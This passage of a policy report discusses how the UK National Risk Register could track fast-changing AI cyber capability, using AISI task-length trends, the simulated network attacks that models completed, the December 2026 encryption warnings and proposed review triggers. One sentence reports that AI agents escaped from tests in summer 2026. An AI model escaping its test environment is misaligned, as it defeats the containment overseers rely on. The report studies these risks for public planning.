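The latest gap between editions was 18 months, and the assessment window for attacks is 24 months. At Narayan's rate, if a model could complete a 16-minute task when one edition came out, its successor could complete a task of more than three hours by the next edition. By the end of the assessment window, that would rise to about seven and a half hours, or a full working day.

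The estimates go out of date quickly. A risk owner who used AISI's November figure would have expected eightfold growth over two years. Three months later, the same calculation gave 34-fold growth.

### The limits of the calculation

AISI does not present its curve as a forecast or a law, and its tests are becoming too easy to measure the newest models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close. AISI can therefore tell that these models are better than their predecessors, but not by how much, or whether progress has permanently sped up. The trend before these models doesn't depend on any single result, since leaving any one model out of the earlier data keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

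The tests also differ from real attacks in ways that both understate and overstate what models can do. They understate it because AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, so that it can compare models over time. They overstate it because the tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. AISI's two larger simulations are closer to a real attack, and Mythos Preview completed one of them in six out of ten attempts and the other in three. Even in these simulations, the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them.

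A model that can complete tasks twelve times as long is not necessarily twelve times as likely to shut down a water company, because an attacker still has to want to do it and defenders have AI too. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots using advanced models have helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. The number of "nationally significant" incidents recorded by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) fell by 61% in the year to August 2026, while AISI's trend implies that the length of tasks models can complete grew about fivefold.

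The calculation can still help officials decide how often to check a score. If, pessimistically, the chance of an attack rises in proportion to task length and so doubles every five months, it would rise fivefold in 11.6 months. That is the width of one of the register's middle likelihood bands. An attack with a 0.5% chance, which scores 2, would reach 6% after 18 months and score 4. Even on this assumption, yearly checks would limit the error to about one band, while an 18-month gap could allow an error of two.

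Officials may already have a reason to check the register's score for cyber attacks. In November 2026 NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The register puts the chance of a serious cyber attack over the same period at 5–25%, a score of 4. Both can be right if the agency expects mostly minor attacks. If it expects attacks as bad as the reasonable worst case, the score looks too low.

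### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the US government.

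This happened less than five months after the latest register, so it is a useful test of what governments do between editions. Governments had already acted when the companies spoke. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies issued a joint statement on 2 December about discoveries by AI companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Its guidance listed older methods that operators should find and remove, and suggested longer keys as a stopgap for systems that could not yet change.

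Britain followed within a day. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected methods now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC urged organisations to follow its existing timetable.

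Officials did not need a risk register to do any of this, and a new edition would have been a poor way to warn anyone. The response was quick once it became public. Its overall speed is unknown because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

The governments could also speed up work that was already under way. They had begun replacing older encryption years earlier because they feared that quantum computers would one day break it. About 70% of British internet traffic already has the new protection, Whitehouse said, and a US order of June 2026 had set deadlines between 2030 and 2035. The replacement methods use different mathematics, so they also protect against the weaknesses that the AI models found. Planning for the consequences of broken encryption was therefore useful even though the cause was different.

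The deadlines are less reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC still gives the highest-priority systems in Britain until the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that its dates "aren't optional". The companies know exactly what is wrong, and their systems are newer than those of a typical hospital or power station, where engineers may have to replace equipment. Their earlier date could reflect greater alarm or an easier job, and a utility manager reading both announcements cannot tell which.

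A register entry could address what essential services should do if an attacker breaks widely used encryption before they have replaced it, which the warnings left open. Banks would need another way to confirm payments, and hospitals would have to decide whether to trust a software update. None of the seven risks added in July covers this, and a broken encryption method would expose many of the targets that the register lists separately at the same time.

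This was also a fairly easy test, because the companies that found the flaws reported them, a replacement was available, and there was no known attack. Governments would have had much less time if a hostile state had found the same flaws first and kept them secret. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

### The case for a slow register

Given how the warnings worked, officials could argue that a register should change slowly. People learn about urgent dangers from alerts, AISI tests new models, and incident teams respond when something goes wrong. The register is for decisions that take years, such as which equipment to stockpile and which exercises to run. Every change to it also creates work for the Local Resilience Forums. If the scores changed every month, many forums would reasonably stop paying attention.

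Listing risks faster would not necessarily produce plans faster. The Cabinet Office is now revising the classified crisis plans known as the "War Books" for the first time since 2004. Before this revision began, the government had published nine of the ten registers, and the list had grown and changed several times.

Events of the past year partly support this argument. The Cabinet Office's review of 2025–26 lists the emergencies that needed a response across government. They included heatwaves, storms, terrorist attacks, an outbreak of meningitis B in Kent and an outbreak of hantavirus on the ship MV Hondius, from which officials brought home more than 20 British people. Before a storm in January, the Cabinet Office sent emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly without having to rewrite the register first.

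But these were all familiar kinds of emergency. The country could respond quickly because it had already built up weather warnings, vaccination teams and counter-terrorism police, along with plans for using them, over a long period.

Much of that preparation is missing for AI agents. In October 2026, the government was still working out how to respond to incidents involving them. AISI can use its tests to warn that a model is dangerous, but a hospital would still need to know what to do. The argument that other bodies can respond quickly enough will be stronger when those bodies have a plan and have practised it.

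Different parts of the register can change at different speeds. The effects of losing water or hospital computers change slowly, so planners can keep those parts of a scenario for years. The likelihood of a cyber attack can change within months, and officials could update that score and its confidence rating on the website without changing the rest of the entry. A forum would need to revise its plans only if the consequences or the advice changed.

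### Revision triggered by tests or incidents

The dynamic process lets officials review a risk whenever circumstances require it, but the government has not published a list of circumstances that would oblige a risk owner to act. Without such a list, an owner can decide that a worrying result is probably unimportant and leave no public record of having considered it.

A test result could be one such trigger. AISI could, for example, require a review when a model first completes one of its simulated attacks, or when its estimate of the doubling time changes by more than a quarter. This would give officials a warning before anyone was harmed. It would also suit AI better than most hazards, because AI models, unlike volcanoes, can be tested in advance.

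Fixed thresholds would need regular updates, though. AISI's longest tasks no longer separate the best models, so a trigger based on them could never fire again. Tests tied to product launches could also miss important changes. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview outperformed the one it first tested, with no new model released. A threshold can also only cover skills that somebody has thought to measure, so a trigger based on AISI's cyber tasks might not have fired for a mathematical breakthrough that weakened encryption.

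Incidents are easier to interpret, because they happen in real systems and leave evidence about what failed. They have also led officials to add entries more often, as the Icelandic volcano did. But something has to go wrong first. Ministers are considering near-miss reporting, which would reduce that problem but would depend on companies admitting their own mistakes, so officials would need some way to check the reports.

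Formal warnings could be a third trigger. If the NCSC told organisations to act urgently on a new danger, the owners of affected risks would have to check their scores. This trigger would have worked for the cryptographic weaknesses, which no published test had predicted and nobody had yet exploited.

These triggers would have fired four times in 2026. AISI sharply revised its doubling time in February and had reported the first completion of both its simulations by May. Agents escaped from tests in the summer, and the encryption warnings came in December. Fully reassessing at least eleven cyber entries each time would have been a lot of work for a small team, and much of it might have changed nothing.

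A short review would be more practical. The risk owner could have 60 days to decide whether to change the scenario, the likelihood or the confidence rating, and would then publish the decision with a brief explanation. One review could cover all the cyber entries. Even a "no change" decision would be useful, because it would show readers that the score had been checked since the last edition. For a sensitive subject such as encryption, officials could publish the date of the review and keep the reasons classified. A yearly check would catch gradual changes that didn't trigger a review.

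Somebody also has to decide when a trigger has been met. The risk owner is the obvious choice, but it has an incentive not to act because a higher score may expose gaps in its own plans. The health department's record on pandemics before Covid-19 is another reason not to rely on the owner alone. The government could let AISI or the chief scientific adviser demand a review, while the risk owner would still set the score and defend it in public.
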